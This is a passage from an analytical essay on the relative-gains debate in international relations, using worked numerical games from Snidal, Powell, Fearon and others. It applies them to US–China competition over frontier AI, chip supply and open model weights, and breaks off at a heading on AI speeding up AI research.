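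The problem can be even worse if only some states contribute. A grant summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, says that Snidal modelled only two cooperating states and that his conclusions fail for public goods among many states. A public good is one that nobody can be kept from using, such as a cleaner atmosphere. The summary relies on its unnamed researcher's master's dissertation, which is weak evidence, but the basic point is easy to check.

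Suppose that A and B are considering an agreement to spend 20 each on a storm-warning system that is worth 30 to every state. Each would gain 10, and any other state would gain 30 because it pays nothing. With no other states, A's utility is 10 − 10*r*, and it should sign if *r* is below 1. With one free-riding state, the average gain of the others is 20, and A should refuse if *r* is above 0.5. With two free riders the limit falls to 0.43, and as their number grows it approaches one third. In this example, each additional free rider makes relative gains a bigger obstacle to cooperation.

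The same summary lists situations that neither model covers, including large groups of cooperating states whose members can leave for another group. Much of international politics is closer to that situation than to a single deal between A and B.

### How many states matter in frontier AI

American companies train the most capable AI models, and their closest competitors are mostly Chinese. The United States also has the most computing power for AI, with China second. The formula allows a somewhat more careful answer than simply calling AI a two-state contest.

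The answer for the United States depends on how much of its concern about other states falls on China, which isn't the same as China's share of the world total. Suppose, for example, that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and all other states together 10%, and that each government worried about the others in proportion to their computing power.

| State deciding | Main rival's share of its concern | Equivalent number of equal states | Limit on *r* for a 25/60 deal |
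| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.60 | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| China | 0.88 | 2.1 | 0.47 |

On these figures, China is much closer to the two-state case than the United States is, because nearly all the computing power outside China is American. The United States faces one clear rival and some smaller holders of computing power. If both governments had an *r* of 0.6, the United States should accept a 25/60 deal that favoured China, but China should reject one that favoured the United States.

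However, computing power is a poor measure of threat. Washington presumably worries much less about a data centre in Britain or Japan than about one in China. If it discounted the computing power of every state except China by 90%, China's share of its concern would rise from 0.60 to 0.94, and the limit on *r* would fall to 0.44. Beijing may well see America's allies as part of American power, in which case their gains would increase its fear of the United States instead of reducing it.

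For a deal between the United States and China, frontier AI is probably very close to the two-state case, equivalent to perhaps 2.1 equal states. More precise figures for computing power wouldn't change that conclusion much. Even if other states tripled their share to 30% at America's expense, the United States would feel safer about a lopsided deal with China only if it came to fear those other states too.

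Relative gains should rarely stop either rival from signing a deal with a smaller state. An agreement between the United States and France, or between China and Brazil, may be as lopsided as 25/60, but the larger state directs little of its concern about relative gains at that partner.

### Chip suppliers, middle powers and companies

Several states that nobody regards as contenders for AI leadership control hardware that the contenders need. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips use. These states hardly affect *s*, because neither the United States nor China fears being overtaken by them, but they do affect whether refusing a deal works.

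Suppose that the United States is considering a chip deal that would bring it 25 and China 60, and that China carries 90% of its concern. If China has no other source of chips, the United States should refuse when *r* is above 0.46. If other suppliers could provide half of China's 60, refusing would only hold back the other half, and the limit would rise to 0.93. If they could provide two thirds, the United States should sign at any *r*. (This leaves aside what the other suppliers themselves would gain.)

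A supply chain with few suppliers therefore makes AI more like the two-state case, as long as those suppliers act together, which they may not. The Dutch government has less reason than the American one to fear a Chinese lead in AI, so it loses more from refusing a sale than it gains in security. If it refuses anyway, its relationship with Washington may explain the refusal better than its own concern about relative gains.

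Middle powers such as France, India and the United Arab Emirates could matter more if they pooled their resources. But a European bloc with its own frontier models would make a US–China deal easier only if the US or China came to see it as a serious rival. A third contender could also make the race less safe, as adding competitors does in some models of AI races.

A middle power can also pass on what it receives. If the United States sells chips to a state that accounts for 1% of its concern, and China accounts for 90%, the deal is worth 25 − 0.6*r* when the buyer keeps all 60. If half of the buyer's gain goes to China, the deal is worth 25 − 27.3*r*, and an American government that cares almost entirely about its position should refuse. So the United States may reasonably ask a friendly state for guarantees about reselling chips, even if it isn't worried about that state itself.

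Companies, not governments, train most of the leading models, which complicates the count of states. A country with five leading developers still counts as one state. If a rival government expects to face whatever all five can produce, it has to worry about their combined gains.

But companies also have competitors of their own, usually more than one. An American chipmaker that refuses a Chinese customer may lose the sale to another American firm, so it can want to sell even when its government would prefer that nobody did. Snidal's argument about many competitors then applies to the company, while the two-state version applies to the government. To act on relative gains in AI, a government first has to stop its own companies from signing deals it would refuse.

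Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a trained model runs on, so that anyone can download them. A government then can't deny a rival the model by refusing a deal, because anyone with a copy can supply it. The rival still needs chips to run the model, and the most capable models may stay private.

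## Powell's model: relative gains matter when force is cheap enough to use

Grieco and Snidal both built a concern for position into states' preferences, but in Powell's 1991 article states care only about their own absolute welfare. A minds B's lead only because B might later use force to take some of what A has. Powell traced changes in states' behaviour, including how much they care about gaps, to changes in the constraints they face. The most important constraint here is the cost of force, *c*, which is what a state loses by using force, whether or not it wins.

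### A deal followed by a chance to attack

A small game shows the logic. Its moves and numbers are illustrative, not Powell's own.

First, A and B each decide whether to keep the 25/60 deal or cheat on it. The payoffs are the same as before. If only A cheats, A gets 40 and B loses 10. If only B cheats, B gets 80 and A loses 10. If both cheat, both get 0.

Next, each state sees what the other gained and decides whether to attack. Each holds half of a territory worth 400, and the winner of a war takes all of it. If the states gained equally, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one gained more, each extra unit adds 0.4 percentage points to its chance. War reduces each side's payoff by *c*.

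If nobody attacks, they play again the following year. Each state uses up its gains within the year, so leads don't accumulate.

If both states keep the deal, B is 35 ahead, so its chance of winning a war is 64%. A 64% chance of 400 is worth 256 on average, 56 more than the 200 B already holds. B should therefore attack if *c* is below 56 and stay at peace if *c* is above it.

If *c* is 200, neither state attacks, whatever happens in the first step. The largest possible lead is the 90 that B gets by cheating A, and that lead makes an attack worth only 144, which is less than *c*. Without the threat of force, the game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that the institutionalists studied, in which the states can sustain the deal if the future is long enough. A has no reason to care that B still gains 35 more than it does every year.

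If *c* is 20, the state that is ahead attacks whenever the two haven't gained equally, and the payoffs change.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps the deal** | A −51, B 96 | A −174, B 204 |
| **A cheats** | A 100, B −110 | A 0, B 0 |

In the top-left cell, A gets 25 from the deal but then loses 56 in expected territory and 20 in the war, so it would rather have no deal. Neither state in this game cares about a gap in gains for its own sake, but both rank the four outcomes as they did under Grieco's formula with *k* at 1, so A is again in what Oye called Deadlock.

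A would refuse the deal even if it were sure that no war would follow. B expects to gain 36 from attacking and A expects to lose 76, a combined loss of 40, so both would prefer a settlement in which A gives B territory worth between 36 and 76. But even the smallest such transfer would take more from A than the 25 it gets from the deal. The threat of force can therefore prevent a deal even if no one uses force, and a long peace between two rivals isn't evidence that they have stopped worrying about an attack.

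At a cost between these two cases, such as *c* = 100, B has no reason to attack if both keep the deal, since it would gain 56 in territory and lose 100. But if B cheats, its lead grows to 90 and an attack would gain it 144. Cheating and then attacking brings B 80 + 144 − 100 = 124, compared with 80 from cheating alone. B therefore keeps the deal only if it values next year at least 0.52 times as much as this year, about twice the 0.25 that is enough when nobody would ever attack. A still has nothing to fear from an honest partner's lead, but it has more reason to fear a dishonest partner, so inspections become more valuable.

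### Sensitivity as a result

A behaves as if its *k* were 0 when *c* is 200 and above 1 when *c* is 20. Its preferences and the split are the same in both cases, so we can calculate the *k* that an observer using Grieco's formula would attribute to A at each cost of force. The table assumes that A gives B the smallest transfer that B would accept instead of going to war.

| Cost of force (*c*) | Transfer needed to buy B off | A's gain from the deal after paying | *k* that an observer would infer |
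| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 56 | −31 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 36 | −11 | 1.03 |
| 31 | 25 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 16 | 9 | 0.46 |
| 56 or more | 0 | 25 | 0 |

A is indifferent when *c* is 31. The inferred *k* is then 0.71, the same threshold that Grieco's formula gives for this deal. If B demands more than its minimum, A will also refuse when *c* is between 31 and 56.

In *Anarchy in international relations theory*, a review of the wider debate, Powell (1994) remarked that Grieco's utility function can be read as a reduced form, which is a short formula that summarises the results of a fuller model without showing what produced them. On this reading, *k* summarises how much A expects to lose later for each unit of B's lead. Powell doubted that Grieco saw it this way, because Grieco seemed to claim that every model of a state's utility must include separate terms for absolute and relative gains. Powell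 replied that this may be true of a particular model but not of every model. In the game above, adding a separate penalty for the gap would be a mistake, because it would count the same expected loss twice.

The two approaches also differ on which deals A should sign. Under Grieco's formula, the decision depends only on the ratio of the gains, so if A should sign the 25/60 deal, it should also sign one worth 50 to A and 120 to B. In Powell's game, if *c* is 60, a gap of 35 isn't enough to make an attack worthwhile, so A signs the 25/60 deal. In the larger deal the gap is 70, B's chance of winning rises to 78%, and an attack brings B 112 in territory at a cost of 60. A would have to hand over at least 52 to prevent the attack, which is more than the 50 it gains, so it refuses the deal. Powell's model can therefore express a realist's belief that large gaps are disproportionately dangerous,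 while Grieco's formula can't.

The cost of force also makes some gaps harmless. When *c* is 20, an attack isn't worthwhile if the lead is 12.5 or less. B could make the 25/60 deal safe by transferring 11.25 to A before the lead affects the military balance, which would leave A with 36.25 and B with 48.75. A would have no reason to insist on closing the rest of the gap.

States in this game aren't defensive in Grieco's sense. If the split were reversed, so that A gained 60 and B gained 25, A would be the one to attack or make demands when *c* was 20. Powell explains why a state with no taste for dominance might value being ahead, but his explanation assumes that any state will use force if it would gain by doing so.

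Powell suggested that both camps may have treated sensitivity to relative gains as a preference because the Prisoner's Dilemma encouraged a related confusion, between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions. A's preference over outcomes might be that it would rather be richer. Its preference over actions, such as signing or refusing, normally depends on what it expects B to do. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cheating is better whatever the other player does, so someone who knows a player's preferences over outcomes can predict its action without considering the other player. The distinction matters once B can later choose whether to attack, because A may then turn down money even though it wants to be richer as much as before.

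### Two theories as special cases

Powell concluded that many of the differences between structural realism and neoliberal institutionalism appear as special cases of his model. When force is too costly to use, states act as institutionalists expect. They ignore gaps in gains, and repeated interaction can sustain deals. When force is cheap enough to use, states act as realists expect and refuse deals that would make them richer. Anarchy allows B to attack in both cases, but A needs to worry about an attack only in the second.

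This makes the dispute easier to test with evidence. Analysts can estimate the cost of a war, unlike *k*, from weapons, geography and past wars, without knowing whether the two states signed a trade deal. If states kept refusing lopsided deals when war was plainly ruinous, that would count against the model. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* lists the offence-defence balance among the features of the security environment that, in Powell's later account, shape how much states care about gaps.

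Estimating *c* is still difficult, and A has to predict its future value. A might sign a twenty-year deal when *c* is 100, but new weapons could reduce *c* to 20 by the tenth year, when B already has its lead. Two nuclear-armed states should have little to fear from unequal gains from trade, because the damage from a nuclear war would far outweigh the value of any territory. But this depends on each side's confidence that its weapons will still deter in future, which missile defences, or conceivably AI, could weaken.

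The danger of a gap also depends on what each side already holds. In Powell's (1996) later bargaining model, the probability of war depends on how far the status quo differs from the distribution of power. When the two roughly match, a state expects to win by force about what it already has, so any gains would be smaller than the losses from fighting.

In the game above, equally strong states start with equal territory, so neither has a reason to attack until the deal makes one stronger. Suppose instead that B holds only 150 of the 400, perhaps because the border dates from a time when B was weaker. With a 64% chance of winning all 400, B can expect 256 from an attack before subtracting the cost of fighting, which is 106 more than it holds. B therefore gains by attacking even when *c* is 100, which was high enough to deter it when the territory was evenly split. If B already held 256, the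 same lead would give it no reason to attack, however low *c* was. A deal is thus more dangerous when it favours a rising state with old grievances than when it favours one that already holds what its strength could win. A could lower the risk by giving up some territory first, but it might reasonably regard this as the loss it hoped to avoid.

### Bargaining power without war

Grieco objects that the model leaves out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. His objection applies even when war is ruled out, because state A could still lose bargaining power.

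Relative gains can matter even when *c* is so high that neither state would ever attack. Suppose A and B will negotiate next year over licence fees worth 100, which two equally advanced states would split evenly. If the 25/60 deal makes A dependent on B's technology, B might be able to get 70 of the 100, which costs A 20. The deal would then be worth 5 to A instead of 25, and an observer would infer a *k* of 0.57.

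A loss of 20 on licence fees isn't enough to make A refuse the deal, but it could be if B might also attack. When *c* is 40, A needs to pay B at least 16 to prevent an attack. The deal is worth 9 to A after that payment alone and 5 after the loss on licence fees alone. With both, A ends up 11 worse off than without a deal, so someone who counted only the military danger would wrongly predict that A signs.

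In the exchange that Grieco and colleagues published in 1993, Powell replied by discussing the value of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. He and Snidal both presented their work as contributing to a theory that draws on realism and neoliberalism and pays attention to context. This is more a defence of a method than a denial that other sources of sensitivity exist, and the defence is fairly persuasive. If A fears a worse licence agreement, a modeller can add the licence negotiation to the game as a later move, as in the example above. A still cares only about its own welfare, and the model shows how much B's lead reduces that welfare.

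But Grieco's objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the cost of force as a test. A high *c* shows that B won't profit from attacking, but A can safely ignore the gap only if B also has no other way to exploit its lead. Adding a move for each of these other ways also makes the theory more flexible. A modeller who can always think of another future negotiation could end up explaining every refusal after the fact, just as Grieco could by choosing *k*.

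### Arms that settle disputes

Fearon's 2018 model of arming and attack includes some of this bargaining power. As in Powell's approach, states don't value being ahead for its own sake. But besides deterring or winning a war, their arms also influence how they resolve a set of disputed issues. A state with a larger navy might get a better fishing agreement without going to war.

Both states would like to spend less on this competition. They can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. If they disarm too far, one of them will find it worthwhile to build up quickly and attack. The constraint is endogenous, meaning that its strictness follows from the states' circumstances in the model rather than being assumed.

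In a simplified version with invented numbers, states A and B have 400 to divide. Of this, 160 is territory, which they hold equally and can gain or lose only through war. The other 240 is the value of the disputed issues, which is divided in proportion to their arms. Each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of their total arms. The winner takes all 400, and attacking costs 32 in addition to the cost of arms.

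If the two states can't agree on a limit, each arms to 60, because up to that point another unit of arms wins more than a unit's worth of the disputed issues. Their forces cancel out, so each state gets half of the 400, minus the 60 it spent on arms, which leaves 140.

A treaty that limited each side to 16 units of arms would leave each with 184 if it held. It would not hold, because a state that secretly armed to 64 would have an 80% chance of winning, worth 320. Subtracting 64 for the arms and 32 for the war would leave it with 224. With a limit of 36, the best attack uses 84 units of arms and has a 70% chance of success. That attack is worth 280 − 84 − 32 = 164, the same as peace, so neither state gains by attacking. The two states can therefore agree to cut their arms from 60 to 36, but no further.

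The threat of ending the treaty can discourage a state from cheating a little to win more of the disputed issues, but it does not deter an attack that would leave nobody able to retaliate.

The remaining 36 is waste from the two states' joint point of view, since they would divide everything in the same way if neither had arms and each could trust the other not to attack. For Fearon, this waste arises because arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for the arms. That state then has less to lose from war, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. In the standard security dilemma, such waste comes instead from uncertainty, because states that are content with their borders can't be sure that others are too.

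In the example, if peacetime arms were free, each state would need about 23 units to deter an attack. But a state that has to pay for 23 units gets only 177 from peace, which makes attacking more tempting, so its rival needs about 31 units to deter it. Paying for 31 reduces the value of peace to 169, which raises the requirement to about 34. The requirement eventually settles at 36. Both states would have to spend this much even if they knew each other's intentions perfectly.

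### What tightens the war constraint

A cheaper war makes the constraint tighter. The next table changes only the cost of attacking.

| Cost of attacking | Lowest arms for each state that prevent war | What each saves by agreeing to a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 64 | Nothing |
| 32 | 36 | 24 |
| 72 | 16 | 44 |
| 200 | 0 | 60 |

At the top of the table, each state needs more arms for deterrence than the 60 it would buy to compete over the disputed issues, so an arms treaty could not cut anything. At the bottom, they could disarm completely. The cost of force determines how much a deal can cut arms here, whereas in Powell's model it determines whether a gap is dangerous enough to stop a deal. Knowing the possible size of the cut may be more useful to a negotiator who has to choose a number for a treaty.

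The constraint also tightens if a state wants its neighbour's land more. If A comes to value total victory at 484 instead of 400, B needs 64 units of arms to deter it, up from 36. That expense makes peace worth less to B, so A has to arm more too. In a published correction to the article, Fearon shows more generally that when states choose their arms simultaneously and compete over issues, an increase in one state's value for territory tends to raise the other's level of arms. He notes a parallel with the political scientist David Lake's argument that democracies may be "powerful pacifists", with little interest in conquest but strong armed forces. A large military is therefore poor evidence that a state wants to attack, since it may be a response to what a neighbour wants.

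Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, even though weapons that favour the attacker would also seem to tighten the constraint. He disputes the usual view that offensive advantage makes states more belligerent and the world more dangerous, both with a formal model that extends Fearon's and with several historical examples. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of a new weapon that helps attackers therefore has to consider how both sides will change their arms in response.

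Fearon's model answers part of Grieco's objection. Suppose A and B each have 36 units of arms and are considering an exchange of military technology that would add the equivalent of 25 units to A's arms and 60 to B's. A would then have 61 and B 96. It still wouldn't benefit either state to attack. But A's share of the disputed issues would fall from 120 to about 93, so the exchange would leave it worse off even though its own forces were much stronger. A should refuse even if it doesn't expect a war or care about its relative position for its own sake.

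In Fearon's model, B's bargaining power comes entirely from its arms. But a state that depends on its partner for chips or fuel can also be forced into a bad agreement, and building more arms may not help. A model that covered this case would have to let economic dependence affect how the states settle their disputes, as the licence-fee example does. Fearon's model therefore accounts for only the part of the loss of bargaining power that Grieco describes which comes from military strength.

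## Converting gains into power: one condition that joins the models

In the game that illustrated Powell's model, each unit of B's lead was assumed to add 0.4 percentage points to its chance of winning a war. A's decision depended heavily on that number. If each unit had added 0.1 points instead, B's lead of 35 would have been worth only 14 in territory, and any cost of force above 14 would have made the lead harmless.

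The conversion rate, *m*, is how much each unit of the gap raises the favoured state's chance of winning a conflict. It is higher for rocket engines, which armed forces can use directly, than for cheaper furniture, which helps them only through tax revenue. Governments sometimes discuss trade in terms of military power. In 2015 Ash Carter, then the American defence secretary, said that passing a Pacific trade agreement was "as important to me as another aircraft carrier" (quoted in Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022, *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*).

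Conversion also takes time, since a state that gets richer this year may need a decade to design and build a new class of warship. In the meantime the gap may widen or close, and A can respond to it.

### The condition

The following condition combines the conversion rate with the quantities from the earlier models. It is only an illustration and does not appear in this form in Grieco, Snidal or Powell.

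Suppose A and B are equally strong, and each holds half of a stake, *Q*, which is the total value that they would be fighting or bargaining over. A deal that gives A *a* and B *b* raises B's chance of winning by *m*(*b* − *a*). B can then expect to win *mQ*(*b* − *a*) by fighting, at a cost of *c*. To avoid a war, A has to concede

*mQ*(*b* − *a*) − *c*

or nothing if this is negative. A should accept the deal if *a* is larger than the concession.

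As in the earlier game, A does better by paying B off than by fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that this holds however much the threatened state must concede, provided that fighting is costly and both sides know the odds and the costs. In the model in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996), each state is unsure how willing the other is to fight, so bargaining can end in war. The formula therefore probably understates A's loss from a gap, because A might misjudge B's willingness to fight and offer too little.

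Let *Q* be 100 and *m* be 0.01, so that each unit of the gap adds one percentage point to B's chance of winning. The 25/60 deal then has these results.

| Cost of force (*c*) | A's concession | A's gain after conceding | *k* that an observer would infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35 | −10 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | −5 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 35 or more | 0 | 25 | 0 |

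A accepts when *c* is above 10, and the gap is harmless once *c* reaches 35.

When *c* is 0, A ends up with *a* − *mQ*(*b* − *a*). This is Grieco's formula with *mQ* in place of *k*, and it accounts for two of the conditions on his list. When states can easily turn gains into capabilities, *m* is higher, so *k* is higher. It is probably also higher between long-term adversaries, because they have more to fight over. When *c* is above 0, the inferred *k* is *mQ* − *c*/(*b* − *a*), or 0 if that is negative, so it rises with the gap *b* − *a*.

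We can bring in Snidal's model by splitting the stake among several rivals. Suppose there are four states, force costs nothing, and A has a separate dispute worth 33.3 with each of the other three. After the 25/60 deal, A concedes 11.7 to B, but it is now 25 ahead of both C and D and can get 8.3 from each. A ends up with 30, more than the 25 it gained from the deal itself. Snidal's formula gives the same answer after rescaling. If A instead has 90 at stake with B and only 5 with each of the others, it concedes 31.5, gets back 2.5 and ends up 4 worse off than with no deal.

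### Gaps that grow or shrink

John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that relative gains matter when they are cumulative, that is, when an advantage today helps a state gain more later. The condition shows how much difference this accumulation can make.

Suppose a deal gives A 25 and B 35, and *c* is 10. The gap is 10, so A concedes nothing and can ignore B's lead. But if the lead doubles twice before B can use it, the gap is 40 and A has to concede 30, which is more than the 25 it gained, so it should refuse the deal. If A catches up just as fast as the lead would otherwise grow, the gap stays at 10 and A should sign.

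More generally, A can accept this deal as long as the gap stays below 35 until B can use it. How long the gap takes to reach 35 depends on its net growth rate, which is the lead's own growth rate minus the catch-up rate.

| Net growth of the gap per year | Years until the gap reaches 35 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 or less | Never |
| 10% | 13.1 |
| 25% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 1.8 |

If B needs five years to turn its lead into weapons, A should sign at a net growth rate of 25% but not at 50%. An error of a few percentage points near the boundary could reverse A's decision. Such rates are hard to estimate in advance, including for frontier AI.

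These figures assume that A's own 25 doesn't grow. If both states invest what they gain and both gains double twice, A has 100 and B has 140. The gap is again 40 and A again concedes 30, but now A keeps 70. So for compounding to block cooperation, the gains from a technology have to compound more for the leader than for the state behind it.

A slowly growing gap also harms A less because A can discount a concession that it will make much later. For example, A might have to concede 30 once the gap has doubled twice. At a discount rate of 5% a year, if the doublings take ten years, the concession is equivalent to a loss of about 18 today, so A should sign. If they take two years, it is equivalent to a loss of about 27 today, so A should refuse.

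### Arming to close the gap

A may also be able to spend some of its gain on arms. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argued that the usual account of relative gains ignores this. If a state can stay safe without spending its entire gain on the military, it is better off trading.

Suppose B puts a share *f* of its 60 into arms. A can match this by spending 60*f*, which leaves it with 25 − 60*f*. This is Snidal's two-state formula with *f* in place of *r*, so A should sign if *f* is below 0.42.

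In practice *f* is usually far lower. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) puts world military spending at a little over 2% of world GDP. If B spends 2% of its gain on arms, A can match that by spending 1.2 and keep 23.8. Matching B would use up A's whole gain only if B gained more than fifty times as much as A. Morrow concluded that relative gains should not block trade even between rivals.

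This argument is strong for ordinary trade, but weaker if A can't buy what it needs to offset B's lead, for instance because B has a technology that nobody will sell. A may also run out of time if B can use its lead before A's new arms are ready.

Garfinkel and colleagues modelled a case in which arming doesn't make the deal acceptable. Two countries are at peace in the first period and decide whether to trade. Each then divides its income between consumption, saving and arms. In the second period, conflict breaks out with a known probability. If it does, the countries divide their combined savings according to how much each has armed.

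A small country next to a large one has little reason to save, because most of the pool will come from its neighbour. It does better by arming to claim a larger share. The large country saves more of its income and arms less. Trade makes both richer, but the smaller country's income rises by a larger percentage, and it spends a larger part of its extra income on arms.

Solving their equations with the values used for one of their graphs, including a 90% chance of conflict, gives these results for three pairs of countries.

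| Resources of the larger and smaller country | Their gains from trade | Larger country's share of all arms without trade | Its share with trade | Its choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 and 20 | 8.5 and 11.3 | 63% | 59% | Trade |
| 90 and 10 | 5.4 and 8.4 | 73% | 67% | Almost indifferent |
| 95 and 5 | 3.4 and 5.8 | 80% | 73% | No trade |

In the last pair, trade lets the smaller country double its arms, from 2 to 4. The larger country had about 8, so it would need 16 to keep its four-to-one advantage. That would cost an extra 8, but trade brings it only 3.4. By Morrow's test, relative gains can block this deal. This happens here because the smaller country spends more than a third of its income on arms, which few countries do outside wartime.

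The larger country refuses to trade only when its partner is tiny. In this example, two equal countries would each gain 26% from trade, so neither would pull ahead. Liberman similarly argued that gaps in the gains from trade are likely to be small between the countries that threaten each other most. In numerical work, Garfinkel and colleagues found that the larger country tends to accept trade with a wider range of partners when conflict is less likely.

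Their model fixes the probability of conflict in advance, so trade can't make war less attractive. Garfinkel and Syropoulos let the two countries choose between war and a settlement, and assumed that war would end their trade. They found that if war is destructive enough, peace is stable no matter how unequal the countries are or how little they gain from trade. The cost of force therefore plays much the same role as it does in Powell's model, even when states choose their own level of arms.

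### Concessions that lead to more demands

The condition has so far assumed that a concession settles the matter. It may not if A gives up something that B can also turn into power, such as a province with a steel industry.

Suppose *m* is 0.0025, *Q* is 100 and *c* is 5. After the 25/60 deal, B's lead of 35 is worth 8.75, which exceeds *c* by 3.75, so A has to concede 3.75. If A concedes something of no military use, B has no reason to ask for more. But if the concession converts into power at the same rate as other gains, each unit conceded widens the gap by two and lets B demand another half unit. A first concedes 3.75, then about 1.9, then about 0.9, and the total approaches 7.5. At the earlier conversion rate of 0.01, each unit conceded would let B demand two more, and B's demands would grow until A had nothing left to give.

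Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem with a model of two states that bargain repeatedly over territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. Fearon found that the states never fight if small transfers of territory change the odds only slightly. The state making demands takes territory in slices, each just small enough that the other prefers giving it up to fighting.

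The long-run outcome depends on returns to size. If extra territory adds less and less to a state's strength, the slices usually lead to a stable and roughly equal division. If it adds more and more, a state that starts out clearly weaker loses nearly everything or disappears, so it can lose its independence without a war.

### A lead that becomes decisive

A lead may also have no effect until it passes a threshold, beyond which its holder is certain to win. The stake is then everything that both states have, so let *Q* be 1,000, with each state holding 500 and *c* at 10. If B's lead passes the threshold, A has to concede 490.

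Neither state knows exactly where the threshold is, but both think it is equally likely to be anywhere between leads of 80 and 120. The 25/35 deal adds 10 to whatever lead B already has.

| B's lead before the deal | B's lead after it | Added chance that the lead is decisive | A's expected loss | A's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Sign |
| 60 | 70 | 0 | 0 | Sign |
| 75 | 85 | 12.5% | 61.3 | Refuse |
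| 90 | 100 | 25% | 122.5 | Refuse |
| 120 | 130 | 0 | 0 | Sign |

Someone who inferred *k* from A's expected losses would get 0 when B's lead was 60 and more than 12 when it was 90. In the last row, A should sign because it has already lost and the deal can't make its position worse.

If the lead also grows, A has to consider how large it will become. A lead of 10 that doubles every year reaches 80 in three years, so the deal in the first row is safe only if A expects to catch up or offset the lead in that time.

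A's fear depends on having a fairly good idea of where the threshold is. If A thought the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between a lead of 20 and a lead of 1,020, an extra 10 within that range would raise the chance that B's lead was decisive by only one percentage point. A's expected loss would be 4.9, and it should sign. Great uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes A behave as it would with smooth conversion. A government that believes a decisive lead is possible, but has no idea how large it must be, has much less reason to refuse a small deal than one that thinks the threshold is close.

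Thresholds can also cause wars that smooth conversion would not. In Fearon's model, the states can fight if a small transfer, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in one side's chance of winning. Any jump is enough if one state is dissatisfied and both care enough about the future. Powell showed that this result depends on treating war as a one-off loss, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction *d* of that stream, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of the benefits. A mountain pass is unlikely to change the chance of winning that much, but a decisive weapon might.

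### Why a promise of restraint doesn't help

B could try to save a deal by promising not to use its full lead. Take the 25/60 deal with *Q* at 100, *m* at 0.01 and *c* at 5. A would have to concede 30, so it refuses and both states get nothing. If B promised to demand only 20 and A could rely on that, A would end up with 5 and B with 80, and both would want to sign. But once B has its lead, it can get 30, because A would rather concede 30 than fight. A can work this out before signing, so it still refuses.

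This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that expects to grow stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use that strength later. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

B need not be dishonest or aggressive for this to happen. In the account of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the two states understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, rather than an attack. Fearon reads the war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling much more of the world's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of bargaining power over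 it.

His example of a refused concession is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* suggests that realists and institutionalists both gave too little thought to the form commitment problems take. According to Powell, these problems cause bargaining to break down into war when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the states would save by avoiding war. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits and both states are patient, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in one period leads the declining state to attack before the shift happens. A slower shift of the same total size may not.

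When the shift would come from a deal, A can prevent it more easily by refusing to sign than by going to war. By refusing, A loses 25, which is usually much less than it would lose in a war. A state may not have this option if its rival is growing stronger without its help. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack in that situation.

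B's promise has some value if the deal has to be renewed. Suppose the gains arrive every year and each state uses them up within the year. If B demanded 30 instead of 20, it would get an extra 10 once, but A could respond by ending a deal worth 80 a year to B, so a patient B would keep its promise. The promise is worthless when the gains come all at once or when B's lead outlasts the deal, because A then has nothing left to withhold.

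B can also transfer some of its gains in advance, so that A doesn't have to trust it later. If B hands over 2 before it can use its lead, the split becomes 27/58 and the gap falls to 31. B can then demand only 26, so A still gains 1 and should sign. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength for this reason. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" the same way. A state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

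Near a threshold, the payment has to close a larger share of the gap between the two gains. In the threshold example, if B already had a lead of 90, it would have to pay A about 3.8 to make the 25/35 deal acceptable. That would close about three quarters of the gap, since a payment of 5 would make the gains equal. In the 25/60 deal, the payment of 2 closed only about a ninth of the gap.

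## Do AI leads grow or shrink?

How much a state should worry about a partner's lead depends partly on how large the lead will be when the partner can use it. In the 25/35 deal, a lead of 10 was harmless, but once it had doubled twice, it was a reason to refuse the deal.

A lead in AI can grow if better AI speeds up the leader's research, but it can also shrink as rivals catch up. Nobody knows very precisely how fast either effect is for frontier AI, but there is now some evidence about both.

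### How AI could speed up AI research

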